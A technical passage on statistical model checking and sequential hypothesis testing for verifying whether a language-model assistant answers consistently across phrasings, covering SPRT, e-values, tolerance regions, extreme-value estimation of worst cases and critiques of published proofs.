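In *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL*, Das and Prabhakar start from a prior distribution for p, usually uniform between 0 and 1. Their test computes the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data averaged over the values of p that satisfy the formula, divided by the average over the values that violate it. The test accepts the formula when the Bayes factor reaches 1/β and rejects it when the factor falls to α, where α is the error rate for rejecting a true formula and β is the rate for accepting a false one.

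In their example, two robots move at random on a square grid, and the formula requires the probability of a collision within a given number of steps to be at most 0.5. On a large grid, the robots start too far apart to meet within three steps. After N pairs of runs without a collision, the Bayes factor is 2^(N+1) − 1, which is 31 for four pairs and 511 for eight. The algorithm doubles its sample each time, so with error rates of 1% it stops after eight pairs.

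Das and Prabhakar report that the SPRT could not decide such cases within 30 minutes because the indifference region "will always contain 0". But with a threshold of 0.5 and a half-width of 0.01, the region runs only from 0.49 to 0.51, and Wald's SPRT would return "below" after 115 pairs without a collision. The problem seems to come from a definition that treats both ends of the interval from 0 to 0.5 as boundaries, although a probability cannot be below 0.

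When both methods gave an answer, the result depended on how close the probability was to the threshold. With a half-width of 0.01, the Bayesian test needed 12 to 57 pairs on average in the easy cases and the SPRT 225 to 512. Part of this gap is inevitable, since no test that requires a lead of 115 can end before the 115th pair. In the one hard case, a small grid with eight steps, the order was reversed:

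| Error rates | Bayesian test | SPRT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,818 | 3,604 |
| 0.001 | 8,786 | 6,144 |

The Bayesian test also gives a weaker guarantee. Its error rates are averages over the prior, so a test with a 1% error rate can be wrong much more often when p is near the threshold if it is wrong less often elsewhere. With a uniform prior and a threshold of 0.5, the test is almost the same as the Clopper-Pearson test, and its probability of error also approaches 50% as p approaches the threshold. An average may be enough for someone who believes the prior, but a tester who has to defend the verdict on one particular assistant probably wants a guarantee for that assistant. Wald's test gives one for every value of p outside the indifference region.

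### Fixing the sample size in advance

The simplest method sets the number of tuples beforehand. Hoeffding's inequality implies that T/N differs from p by more than ε with probability at most δ if

`N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)`

PRISM offers this as one of its four simulation methods. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, N is 26,492, whatever the true value of p. The tester gets an estimate of p to within 0.01 instead of only a yes or no, which is useful if the shop hasn't decided on a threshold yet.

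The next table compares how much sampling is needed for a threshold of 0.5 and error rates of 1%. The Clopper-Pearson numbers are for a sample whose rate of agreement equals the true value, and they do not include the correction for repeated looks.

| True value | SPRT, half-width 0.01 | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 5,600 | 13,600 | 26,492 |
| 0.54 | 1,438 | 870 | 26,492 |
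| 0.90 | 144 | 11 | 26,492 |

The number of samples the Clopper-Pearson test needs grows with the inverse square of the actual distance between p and the threshold. The test therefore needs fewer samples than the SPRT when p is far from the threshold and more when p is near it.

Testers don't have to program all this themselves. *Statistical Model Checking for Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Real-Valued Signals* (Arora, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) adds a logic of this kind to a prototype of Uppaal SMC, an established tool for simulating systems with clocks and continuous quantities, and uses it to analyze three side-channel attacks. Testing a language model is easier in one respect, because steps 1 to 3 only require a script that sends prompts and compares the answers.

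### More pairs from the same runs

Each pair in these tests uses two new answers, which seems wasteful. Suppose the shop wants to know how often an answer to phrasing A agrees with an answer to phrasing B. The true value is 0.70 × 0.66 + 0.20 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.518. With 100 answers to each phrasing, a tester could form 100 separate pairs, or 10,000 pairs by comparing every answer to A with every answer to B. The tester can avoid making the 10,000 comparisons by counting the decisions for each phrasing and substituting the observed frequencies for the true probabilities in the calculation above.

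The average over all 10,000 pairs is an unbiased estimate of 0.518, and a better one than the average over 100 separate pairs. However, the pairs are not independent. If the 100 answers to A happen to include too many approvals, this affects all 10,000 comparisons. The standard deviations show how much the additional pairs help:

| Answers per phrasing | Separate pairs | All pairs | All pairs, if they were independent |
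|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.0005 |

With 100 answers per phrasing, all 10,000 pairs together give an estimate about as precise as 219 independent pairs would. That is a little more than twice the 100 separate pairs, and the ratio doesn't increase much with more answers. Ten times as many answers reduce the error by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10, whether the test uses separate pairs or all pairs.

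The error has two parts. One comes from chance variation among individual pairs and becomes negligible when there are n² of them. The other comes from the n answers to each phrasing, because some match more of the other phrasing's answers than others do. For example, an approval in response to A agrees with 66% of the answers to B, but an escalation agrees with only 12%. This part shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. It vanishes when all answers have the same chance of a match, as with two fair coins, and the total error then falls in proportion to 1/n.

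A tester who applies a test that assumes independent pairs to all 10,000 pairs will be far too confident. The estimate falls below 0.5 in about 30% of such experiments, although the true value is 0.518. If the pairs were independent, this would happen about once in 6,000 experiments. A safe alternative is Hoeffding's inequality, which also holds for the average over all n² pairs if one sets N to n, the number of answers per phrasing. The resulting bound is no tighter than the one for n independent pairs. To benefit from the additional pairs, one can estimate the standard deviation by resampling whole answers, together with all the pairs they belong to.

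## The cost of testing whether two probabilities are equal

The refund formula compares the unknown probability p of approval under phrasing A with the unknown probability q of approval under phrasing B. The algorithm of Carelli and Finkbeiner can check an equation such as p = q exactly on a known Markov chain, but no number of sampled answers can confirm that p = q.

### Why samples can't confirm equality

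Suppose a test uses 1,000 answers to each phrasing and returns "equal" with probability 0.99 whenever p = q. If q then changes by a small amount d, the probability of any event that depends on 1,000 draws changes by at most 1,000 · d. For d = 0.00001 this is 0.01, so the test still returns "equal" with probability at least 0.98, even though p and q now differ. A larger sample makes the undetectable differences smaller but does not eliminate them.

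Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, generalize this. They call a hypothesis verifiable if, for every error rate, there is a test that wrongly accepts it at most that often and, if it is true, accepts it with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. They prove, under mild conditions, that a hypothesis is verifiable exactly if it is an open set, which means that if it is true, it stays true under small enough changes to the probabilities. The hypothesis p = q is not open, because arbitrarily small changes to p or q can make them unequal. The hypothesis p ≠ q is open, so samples can refute equality but not establish it.

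*Sequential algorithms for testing identity and closeness of distributions* (Fawzi, Garivier and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that uses this asymmetry. If two distributions over a few outcomes differ by d, the test stops after on the order of log log(1/d)/d² samples. If they are equal, it is meant to run forever. Two phrasings will hardly ever have exactly equal probabilities, so such a test would eventually reject almost any assistant.

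### Tolerance and indifference region

With a tolerance t, the requirement becomes |p − q| ≤ t, and the diagonal p = q widens into a band. The inside and outside of the band are both open sets, so samples can establish that a pair (p, q) lies in either one. The only remaining difficulty is at the edges, where samples can't reliably distinguish a pair just inside the band from one just outside it. The test therefore also needs an indifference region, where |p − q| is between t − w and t + w.

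The tolerance t is part of the requirement and sets how large a gap the shop accepts, so changing it changes which assistants should pass. The half-width w is a setting of the test. The error guarantee applies only when the gap is at least w away from t, and the choice of w affects how many samples the test needs. With t = 0.05, w = 0.005 and error rates of 1%, an assistant with a gap of up to 0.045 should pass with probability at least 99%, and one with a gap of 0.055 or more should fail with probability at least 99%. Between these values, either answer is acceptable.

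It is easy to confuse these numbers with each other or with the error rate. Wang and colleagues' paper reports results for indifference regions of 0.01 and 0.001, but their slides label the same column "significance". The paper must be right, because the tables mostly show ten times as many samples for the smaller value. Lowering the error rates from 0.01 to 0.001 would require only about 50% more, since it raises the log-likelihood ratio that the SPRT requires from 4.6 to 6.9.

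### The SPRT in two or more dimensions

Wang and colleagues treat a formula with several probabilities as a statement about a point. For the refund assistant, the point is (p, q), and the formula holds if it lies in the band. The indifference region separates an inner region, where the gap is at most 0.045, from everything outside an outer region, where the gap is more than 0.055. After N answers to each phrasing, the test does the following:

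1. It computes the observed point, which consists of the two observed approval rates.
2. If this point lies between the inner and outer regions, the test draws more answers.
3. If the point lies in the inner region, the test looks for the strongest competitor. This is the point s outside the outer region that makes the data most probable.
4. It then picks the point r of the inner region that is hardest to tell apart from s. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio per sample if r is true.
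5. It answers "within tolerance" if the data are more than 99 times as probable under r as under s (for error rates of 1%). Otherwise it draws more answers.

If the observed point lies outside the outer region, the test does the same with the roles of the regions exchanged.

Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 answers to one phrasing are approvals, and 6,600 of 10,000 answers to the other. The observed gap is 0.04, so the point is in the inner region. The strongest competitor is about (0.707, 0.652), with a gap of 0.055, and the matching inner point is about (0.702, 0.657), with a gap of 0.045. The data are about ten times as probable under the inner point as under the competitor, which isn't enough. If the rates stay the same, the ratio reaches 99 after about 20,000 answers to each phrasing.

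For a narrow indifference region, the logarithm of the ratio is roughly 2Nw(t − g)/v, where g is the observed gap and v = p(1−p) + q(1−q). The number of answers per phrasing is therefore about

`N ≈ v · ln((1−α)/α) / (2w · |t − g|)`

with the true gap for g. This has the same form as the formula for a single probability. There is one difference in behavior. An ordinary SPRT ends even if the true value lies in the indifference region, while step 2 can keep this one running forever.

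### The proof of the error guarantee

Theorem 4 of the paper states that the error rates of this test don't exceed the chosen levels, but its proof contains an invalid step. The proof is meant to show that r is the worst case in the inner region, so that the test is at least as reliable if the true point is some other inner point r′. It shows that the *average* log-likelihood ratio of r′ against s is at least as large as that of r against s, and concludes that the ratio exceeds any given limit at least as often. A larger average doesn't imply this. For example, a quantity that is 0 or 30 with equal probability has a higher average than one that is always 10, but it exceeds 5 only half the time.

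A second problem is that Wald's argument requires two hypotheses that are fixed before sampling, but here r and s both depend on the data and change with every new answer. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that a likelihood ratio exaggerates the evidence if its numerator, here the likelihood of r, is fitted to the same data. Fitting s to the data is harmless, because s is the best case for the hypothesis that the test is about to reject, and dividing by its likelihood can only understate the evidence.

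The theorem holds only approximately for a straight band, a narrow indifference region and a large sample. The log ratio 2Nw(t − g)/v then hardly depends on where r and s lie along the band, so the test behaves almost like an ordinary SPRT for the gap, with error rates close to the intended ones. The theorem remains unproved for other regions or for small samples.

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, show how to get an exact guarantee. The denominator is still the highest likelihood the data can have under the hypothesis being tested, but the numerator uses an estimate made from other data. In the sequential version, the numerator multiplies the probabilities of the answers, each calculated from an estimate based only on *earlier* answers. If the hypothesis in the denominator is true, the probability that this ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. *Universal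 Inference with Composite Likelihoods* (2020) proves such a bound for a sequential test of this kind.

The shop could run two of these ratios, one against "the gap is at least 0.05" and one against "the gap is at most 0.05", and stop when either reaches 100. This needs no indifference region, but if the gap is exactly 0.05, the test will probably never stop. It also needs more answers. When the true gap is 0.04, a rough calculation gives 150,000 answers to each phrasing instead of 20,000, mostly because the test has to estimate p and q for the numerator as it runs.

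Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) surveyed statistical model checking tools in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* and found that many use methods that give wrong results more often than their stated error rates.

### Four case studies

Wang and colleagues ran each of their tests 100 times with error rates of 1%. The average numbers of samples were:

| Case study | Indifference region 0.01 | Indifference region 0.001 |
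|---|---|---|
| GabFeed chat server | 370–610 | 2,200–6,200 |
| Parallel threads | 650–770 | 6,600–7,600 |
| Dining cryptographers | 280–1,100 | – |
| Cache replacement | 110–1,200 | 1,000–11,000 |

**GabFeed** is a chat server whose authentication time reveals how many bits of its secret key are 1. For two keys, the formula compares the probabilities that the program finishes within 60, 90 or 120 seconds. The test found a leak at tolerances of both 0.05 and 0.1.

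**Parallel threads** is the leaking program from the previous section, with 20, 50 or 100 threads. The secret affects which thread is likely to write the public output last.

In the **dining cryptographers** problem, a group wants to know whether one of them paid for dinner, without finding out who. Each pair of neighbors shares a secret coin toss. Each cryptographer announces whether the two coins they can see match, except that one who paid announces the opposite. The formula being tested requires that the result of a shared coin toss change the probability of the final result by no more than the tolerance. With 100 cryptographers, the test confirmed this after 280 samples for a tolerance of 0.2, 520 for 0.1 and 1,000 for 0.05. This pattern fits the formula for N, in which halving the tolerance doubles the number of samples if the true gap is zero.

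The cache overwrites a random line when it is full, which protects against some attacks but makes it slower. To meet the performance requirement, T hits in a row must be more probable, by a given margin, than exactly one miss in T accesses. For T = 10, the test needed 110 to 120 samples with the wider indifference region. For T = 20, it needed 600 to 1,200 because the two probabilities are closer together.

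As with a single probability, a tenfold narrower indifference region cost only about ten times as many samples in most settings, because the true gaps were far from the tolerance. (In the GabFeed tests with a limit of 120 seconds, the increase was only sixfold.)

Across all 32 settings, the test was wrong in 3 of 3,200 runs, whereas error rates of exactly 1% would have produced about 32 wrong answers. This is consistent with the approximate guarantee, but most of these cases were easy, so the results provide little evidence about gaps close to the indifference region.

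### What the refund question costs

The shop may first want to estimate the size of the gap, say to within 0.01 at 99% confidence. Each pair of answers, one to each phrasing, gives a difference of −1, 0 or 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to these differences requires 2 · ln(200)/0.01², or about 106,000 pairs. Because the two answers in a pair are independent, the shop can apply the inequality to the individual answers instead, which halves the number to about 53,000 pairs. The normal approximation gives about 33,000 answers per phrasing in the worst case, where both probabilities are 1/2, and 28,800 when they are 0.70 and 0.66.

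A yes-or-no result can require fewer answers, depending on the tolerance. With w = 0.005, a tolerance of 0.10 requires about 3,300 answers per phrasing. A tolerance of 0.05 requires 20,000, and so does a tolerance of 0.03, which the assistant's difference exceeds by as much as it falls below 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.04, the guarantee no longer holds and the test may never end.

The shop probably can't know in advance that a tolerance of 0.04 would be an unlucky choice, and it may have no good reason to choose 0.05 over 0.06. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, discuss the same difficulty in clinical trials meant to show that two treatments are practically equivalent. The standard method takes "the difference is at least t" as the hypothesis to refute, so a small sample never counts as evidence of equality. Koobs and Koning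 prefer to report the smallest tolerance that the data support. With 10,000 answers per phrasing and an observed gap of 0.04, the shop could be 99% confident that the true gap is below 0.055. With 20,000 answers, the bound would be 0.051.

Critics object that this procedure "rejects" a hypothesis chosen because it can be rejected, so it doesn't control an error rate in the usual sense. Koobs and Koning reply that a bound is more useful to decision-makers because, if a larger gap does more harm, they can be 99% confident that the actual harm is no greater than the harm at the reported bound. This seems right for the shop, which can compare one bound with several possible tolerances, provided it fixed the confidence level beforehand.

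### Rare outcomes and ratios

A tolerance of 0.05 is too loose for rare outcomes. If the assistant insults one customer in a thousand under one phrasing and twenty in a thousand under the other, the gap is 0.019, which is within the tolerance. A limit on the ratio makes more sense here, but estimating a ratio of small probabilities takes many samples. The table shows roughly how many answers per phrasing are needed for 99% confidence. The last row is invented.

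| Outcome | Probabilities | Difference to within 0.01 | Ratio to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.70 and 0.66 | 28,800 | 690 |
| Escalation | 0.10 and 0.12 | 13,000 | 11,900 |
| Insult | 0.001 and 0.0012 | a few hundred | 1.3 million |

The precision of an estimated ratio depends on how often the outcome occurs in the sample, so the number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the outcome's probability.

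For ratios, the assumptions of the multi-dimensional SPRT are also too weak to guarantee that the hypotheses are separated. Suppose the requirement is p ≤ 1.25 · q, with an inner region p ≤ 1.2 · q and an outer region p ≤ 1.3 · q. Wang and colleagues require a positive Hausdorff distance between the two regions, which they take to mean that the hypotheses are separated. But this distance is positive if the regions differ anywhere. Here their boundaries meet at the point where both probabilities are 0, and the test can take arbitrarily long close to that point.

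### Many phrasings at once

A hundred phrasings form 4,950 pairs, and each pair is compared on three outcomes, so the refund formula contains 14,850 comparisons. False alarms add up, as they do with sampled schedulers. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly consistent assistant could produce about 150 of them.

Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons solves this problem. The sample size grows only logarithmically as the error rate shrinks. The likelihood ratio required to answer "outside the tolerance" rises from 99 to about 1.5 million, but its logarithm only triples, so detecting a pair that really is outside takes three times as many answers. The limit for "within tolerance" can stay at 99, because an inconsistent assistant passes only if every comparison passes, including one that should fail, and the probability of that is already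 at most 1%. All comparisons can use the same answers, because the sum of their error rates bounds the overall error rate even when the tests are dependent.

A shop will also want to test many requests, each in two phrasings. Pooling all the answers could hide effects that run in opposite directions for different requests. *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (2023) gives a test that compares the two groups within each stratum (here, each request) and then combines the evidence across strata.

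### Whole distributions

A test can compare whole distributions instead of comparing outcomes one by one. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. For the refund phrasings, this distance is 0.04, the difference in the probability of approval.

When there are few outcomes, testing whether two distributions are equal takes only slightly more samples than comparing two probabilities. Fawzi and colleagues show that a test with a fixed sample size needs about 4 · ln(1/δ)/ε² samples from each distribution to distinguish equal distributions from ones at least ε apart with an error rate of δ. A sequential test needs about a quarter of that. For ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.01, these leading terms are 11,500 and 2,900. The number of outcomes appears only in the smaller terms.

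With many outcomes, their number k dominates. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that the best possible test needs, up to a constant factor,

`max( k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), k^(1/2)/ε² )`

samples, where ε is now twice the total variation distance. For a million possible answers and ε = 0.1, this is about 215,000. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) explains why fewer than about k^(2/3) samples fail in the worst case. Two distributions can share a set of fairly common outcomes and differ only in a large number of rare ones. Few of the rare outcomes turn up twice in the sample, and the many repetitions of common ones drown out what little they reveal.

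The error rate δ matters less here because the first term grows only with the cube root of ln(1/δ) (*Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, 2020). Reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% increases that term by about 26%.

These bounds apply to distinguishing exactly equal distributions from clearly different ones. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) shows that allowing a tolerance makes the problem much harder. If distributions up to ε₁ apart must pass and those at least ε₂ apart must fail, the number of additional samples needed is between k/log k and k, times the larger of ε₁/ε₂² and its square. For a million answers, ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.1, and again ignoring constant factors, this is between 1.8 million and 25 million samples instead of 215,000. At that point one might as well estimate the whole distribution. Testing a language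 model requires a tolerance, and the model has far more than a million possible answers, so sorting the texts into a few decisions first takes far fewer samples.

### Tests that may stop at any time

Stopping when the results look convincing invalidates an ordinary test with a fixed sample size. Recent work on anytime-valid tests builds on *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from data whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Betting on Bets* (2026) describes the running product of e-values as the wealth of a skeptic who bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the game is fair or unfavorable to the skeptic, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the skeptic's wealth ever reaches 100 times the initial stake is at most 1%. The tester can therefore check the product after every answer and reject the hypothesis as soon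 as it reaches 100.

*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) gives such a bet for the hypothesis p = q. Suppose that the skeptic suspects values of 0.70 and 0.66, with an average of 0.68. For each pair of answers, the wealth is multiplied by the probability of that pair under the suspected values, divided by its probability if both were 0.68:

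- only A leads to approval: 0.238/0.2176, or about 1.094;
- only B leads to approval: 0.198/0.2176, or about 0.910;
- both lead to approval: about 0.999;
- neither does: about 0.996.

If p and q are equal, whatever their common value, the expected factor is at most 1. If they are 0.70 and 0.66, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.0018 per pair on average, so the wealth takes about 2,500 pairs to reach 100. *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing* (2026) calls this average growth the e-power of a test. In practice the skeptic doesn't know p and q. *Optimal E-Values for Exponential Families* (2024) describes the standard solution, which spreads the stake over many possible values of p and q and needs somewhat more data.

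The same idea yields confidence intervals that remain valid at every moment during sampling. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) provides them for differences, ratios and odds ratios of two probabilities. The shop can use such an interval for the difference and stop sampling as soon as the interval lies entirely inside or entirely outside its tolerance.

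Allowing a test to stop early can reduce its power when the number of observations is limited. In an example from *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025), an ordinary test detects an effect in 100 observations with probability 91%, while a test that stops when the likelihood ratio is high enough detects it with probability 79%, even when designed using the true effect size. The paper shows how to convert any test for a fixed number of observations into an anytime-valid test that has the same power after that number of observations. The converted test can still stop early if the evidence is overwhelming, but the tester has to commit to the maximum number of observations in advance.

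## Nested probabilities and worst cases over inputs

A shop that can't predict how its customers will word their requests may ask about the worst phrasing: how often does the assistant refuse a request in the wording that leads to the most refusals? In Quantitative Hyper-Logic (QHL), whose quantifiers return numbers, this is

`MAX π₁ . E π₂~same(π₁,π₂) . refuse(π₂)`

The outer run supplies a phrasing, and the inner expectation averages over the answers to it. With only phrasings A and B, the value is 0.22. The tester needs many answers to each phrasing before comparing phrasings. Each answer either is a refusal or isn't, so with only one answer per phrasing, the largest value in any sizable sample would be 1.

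The largest refusal probability is straightforward to estimate if the phrasings can be listed. For 100 phrasings, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 10,368 answers to each, about a million in total, are enough to estimate it to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. Estimation is harder when there are too many phrasings to list and the tester can only sample from them.

Nested averages avoid this problem. To estimate the agreement probability, E π₁ . E π₂ . *agree*, one can average over 4,611 independent pairs. The numbers of samples needed at the two levels multiply only when a maximum, a minimum or a threshold separates the levels.

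### The recursive algorithm

Suppose the tester wants the value to within ε = 0.02, with a failure probability of at most δ = 0.05. The algorithm that Ahmadian and Torfah propose works as follows:

1. **Divide the tolerance.** Errors at different levels add up, so each of the two quantifiers may be off by 0.01.
2. **Divide the failure probability.** Half of δ, 0.025, covers the risk that the sampled phrasings give a wrong maximum. The other half covers all the inner estimates together.
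3. **Draw phrasings in batches of 100.** Nobody knows in advance how many batches the test will need, so batch m gets the fraction 6/(π²m²) of the second 0.025. These fractions add up to 1 over infinitely many batches. The first batch gets 0.0152, or 0.000152 per phrasing.
4. **Estimate each inner average.** The inner quantifier also reserves half of its budget for a deeper level, although there is none here, which leaves 0.000076. Hoeffding's inequality then requires ln(2/0.000076)/(2 · 0.01²) answers, or 50,891 before rounding the budget. The smaller budgets of the next two batches raise this to 57,822 and 61,877.
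5. **Fit the tail.** The algorithm keeps the averages above a high threshold u, such as the 95th percentile, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to their excesses over u. In this distribution, an excess is larger than y with probability (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is negative, the distribution ends at −σ/ξ, and the estimated maximum is u − σ/ξ. Otherwise the estimate is infinite, unless the tester restricts the fit to endpoints that are possible, such as probabilities up to 1.
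6. **Stop or continue.** The fit also yields an error margin for the endpoint. The algorithm stops when this margin is at most 0.01 and otherwise draws more phrasings.

A theorem from extreme value theory justifies this choice by showing that, for a large class of distributions, the distribution of excesses over a threshold approaches the generalized Pareto form as the threshold rises. For a minimum, the same result applies to the lower tail.

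### What two levels cost

If the test stops after three batches, it has used 100 · (50,891 + 57,822 + 61,877) = 17,059,000 answers, or about 8.5 billion tokens at 500 tokens per answer. The same method needs only 50,752 answers to estimate the difference between two probabilities to within 0.02.

In general, a two-level formula with M outer samples costs about

`M · 2 ln(2/δ′) / ε²`

where δ′ is the budget for one inner estimate. The tolerance matters much more than δ′. The error margin of the fitted maximum shrinks with the square root of M, so M also grows as 1/ε² once the minimum number of batches no longer suffices. The total then grows as 1/ε⁴, and halving the tolerance multiplies the cost by sixteen.

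Requiring the same phrasing can further multiply the number of runs needed. Ahmadian and Torfah use rejection sampling, which draws runs at random and discards those that don't meet the condition. If a phrasing makes up a share s of all runs, the tester needs 1/s runs on average to get one usable run. The outer sample picks that phrasing with probability s, so the average over all phrasings equals the number of phrasings, even if their shares are unequal. With 1,000 phrasings, 17 million usable answers would take 17 billion runs.

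For a language model, one can avoid this by sending the chosen phrasing directly. Conditions on the model's own behavior require more runs. If a formula concerns only conversations in which the assistant first asks for a receipt, and this happens in 2% of runs, about 49 of every 50 runs are discarded. Stopping a run as soon as it violates the condition saves some tokens. Restarting from a saved point saves more, but for an agent this requires restoring its files and tools as well as the text.

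### Experiments with SVHyper

Ahmadian and Torfah implemented the algorithm in a tool called SVHyper and tested three nested formulas with δ = 0.05. The first expresses the probability that an attacker's best single password guess succeeds. The second expresses the largest expected difference in power, in millivolts, between runs with the same plaintext on a simulated chip whose power consumption depends on a secret key. The third expresses the smallest expected number of different senders in a batch, for a network node that shuffles messages to hide their senders.

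| Example | Samples | Tolerance | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, 10⁴ possible | 17.1 million | 0.02 | 0.188 | 0.185 |
| Passwords, 10⁶ possible | 17.1 million | 0.02 | 0.076 | 0.074 |
| Passwords, 10¹² possible | 37.1 million | 0.02 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Power, 4-bit register | 0.64 million | 4 | 7.22 | 7.0 |
| Power, 8-bit register | 1.5 million | 4 | 11.35 | 12.0 |
| Power, 16-bit register | 341 million | 4 | 21.23 | 22.0 |
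| Batches of 15 messages | 8.1 million | 2 | 3.95 | 4.0 |
| Batches of 15 messages | 20.9 million | 1.5 | 3.97 | 4.0 |

All the estimates are within the tolerance, though a tolerance of 4 is large for a true value of 7. The 16-bit test took 23 minutes on a fast simulator. For the message batches, reducing the tolerance from 2 to 1.5 required 2.6 times as much computation, and 3.2 times as much for batches of ten. The 1/ε⁴ rule predicts a factor of 3.2.

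The password totals match steps 1 to 4 exactly if the tool drew three batches of guesses for the smaller dictionaries and six for the largest. Each maximum is therefore estimated from only 300 to 600 guesses. This was enough because the best guess is also the most common password, and the guesses presumably follow the same distribution as the passwords. If all 10,000 passwords were equally likely guesses, 300 draws would include the best one only 3% of the time. In every row, the best guess should have come up more than twenty times. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, the tail would therefore consist mostly of repeated estimates of a single number, and the fit would describe the random errors in those estimates. This could explain why all five published password estimates are slightly too high. Taking the largest observed average would have worked about as well.

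SVHyper also reran several single-level case studies from the HyperPCTL* paper and reached the same verdicts, usually with far more samples. For the chat server GabFeed, it used 203,008 samples where the sequential test had needed a few hundred, but it also returned the size of the gap. One of its verdicts is doubtful. With a limit of 150 steps, it estimated the gap at 0.011 and counted this as a violation of the permitted 0.01. The estimate may be off by 0.01, so the true gap could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.021.

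### When the fitted maximum is wrong

Ahmadian and Torfah state as a theorem that the result is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. This can't hold in general for maxima. Suppose one customer in 10,000 uses a phrasing that the assistant always refuses, while every other phrasing has a refusal probability of at most 0.22. The true maximum is 1, but 300 sampled phrasings miss the exception 97% of the time, and the fit then extrapolates from ordinary phrasings to a value near 0.22. To include the exception with 95% probability, the tester would need about 30,000 phrasings, which would require roughly three billion answers under the same budget rules. No other analysis of the 300 phrasings would help, because samples that miss the exception look just like samples from an assistant without one.

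The theorem's proof relies on the tail being regular and the sample being large enough for the approximations to hold. It also has two more specific problems:

- The proof assumes that errors of at most 0.01 in the inner averages change the result by at most 0.01. This is true of the largest observed average but not of a fitted endpoint. With σ = 0.01, a change in ξ from −0.2 to −0.1 moves the endpoint from 0.05 to 0.10 above the threshold. When a fit uses 15 excesses, which is 5% of 300 phrasings, ξ has a standard error of about 0.2.
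- The usual formula for the error margin requires ξ to be above −1/2, so the values must thin out faster than linearly toward the maximum. Values spread evenly up to the maximum have ξ = −1.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors (2025)* predicts the highest probability of an unwanted behavior to expect among n future queries, which is a quantile rather than an absolute maximum. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in an evaluation set and extends it to larger n. According to the paper, the forecast depends on which queries happen to be in the set, and the set may be too small to show the extreme tail.

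The inner level can be difficult too, if the behavior is rare for every input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. (A classifier decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, this alone would affect 63% of requests.)

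Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare behavior with fewer samples. They drew answers from a modified model that produces the behavior more often, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 could be enough for a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have only about a 5% chance of finding even one such answer in 500 samples. The method requires the probabilities that both models assign to each answer, so it doesn't work on a model that only returns text. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They used extreme value theory to predict the worst case on unseen queries, and report that the predictions were accurate.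 But because wording can have such large effects, an exception among the unsampled queries is more plausible.

### Yes-or-no relations

The Pareto fit fails if the innermost function only takes the values 0 and 1 and no average comes between it and the maximum. All the excesses are then equal, so there is no tail to fit. For this case, Ahmadian and Torfah use a one-sided sequential test. When searching for a maximum, the test returns 1 as soon as any sampled run has the value 1. If the first n runs all have the value 0, it returns 0, where n is the smallest number for which (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ. With ε = δ = 0.05, n is 59.

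Here ε limits the share of runs that the test may overlook, rather than the error in the result as before. A result of 0 means that runs with the value 1 may still exist but probably make up less than 5% of all runs.

An experiment with a hardware bus shows the difference. The exact model checker MCHyper found that information about an address leaks to the data line, which violates a HyperLTL formula over two runs. But SVHyper, using 90,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.05, reported that the formula held. The sample count matches the paper's rules if the tool compared each of 200 outer runs with 400 or 500 inner ones. If the same 90,000 runs had been grouped into 45,000 independent pairs and none had violated the formula, they would have shown with 95% confidence that fewer than one random pair in 15,000 violates it.

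Even that might not have exposed the leak, because the formula only restricts pairs of runs whose relevant inputs agree at every step, and random pairs rarely do. A tester who can set the inputs should give both runs the same relevant inputs and sample only what remains random.

### Claims about most inputs

Nested operators in HyperPCTL* replace the maximum with a share. The shop could require that more than 99% of requests use a phrasing with a refusal probability below 0.25:

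```
P^π₁[ P^π₂[same(π₁,π₂) ∧ refuse_π₂]
        < 0.25 · P^π₂[same(π₁,π₂)] ] > 0.99
```

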